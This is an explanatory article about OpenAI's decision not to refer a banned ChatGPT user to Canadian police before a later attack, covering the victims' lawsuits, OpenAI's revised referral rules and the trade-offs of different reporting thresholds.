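
About a dozen employees discussed what to do. Some thought the messages might signal real violence and wanted OpenAI to alert Canadian police, but its leaders decided against it. OpenAI banned the account and said the conversations had not met its threshold for a referral, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. It contacted the police after the attack.

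The filter had therefore done its job by picking out the conversations, and the employees had done theirs by recognising them as serious enough for a ban. The failure came afterwards, in the decision about whom to tell. The ban also did not end the attacker's use of ChatGPT. OpenAI later found a second account that it had not connected with the first.

Families of victims sued OpenAI in British Columbia and California, alleging that the company knew of a specific danger, that its leaders overruled safety staff who wanted to call the police, and that its ban did little to stop the attacker from returning. OpenAI said that it had seen no credible or imminent plan in June, and that the attacker had got around its systems for keeping banned users out. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police.

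OpenAI changed its rules within weeks of the attack. It can now refer an account even if the user hasn't mentioned a target, a method and a time. Experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. The company also set up a direct contact with the Canadian police and promised to get better at detecting banned users who return. It told the Canadian government that it would have referred the account under the new rules.

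The old threshold had a plausible rationale. Many people write violent fiction or vent their anger at a chatbot, and very few of them attack anyone. If one in 5,000 of the users whom staff discussed in this way later attacked someone, referring all of them would mean 4,999 needless police inquiries for each attacker. Some of those inquiries would frighten or endanger people who had done nothing wrong, and so many referrals could lead the police to take each one less seriously. Many people would still accept these harms for a chance to prevent a mass shooting, provided the police could do something useful with the information.

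The requirement of imminence is harder to defend. The attack came about eight months after the ban, and someone who plans that far ahead may have no date to mention. Some employees saw the danger in June 2025, though it may seem more obvious now to people who read the messages knowing about the attack. A rule requiring an outside assessment whenever a trained reviewer had a serious concern would have caught this case, but it would also have referred many others that came to nothing.
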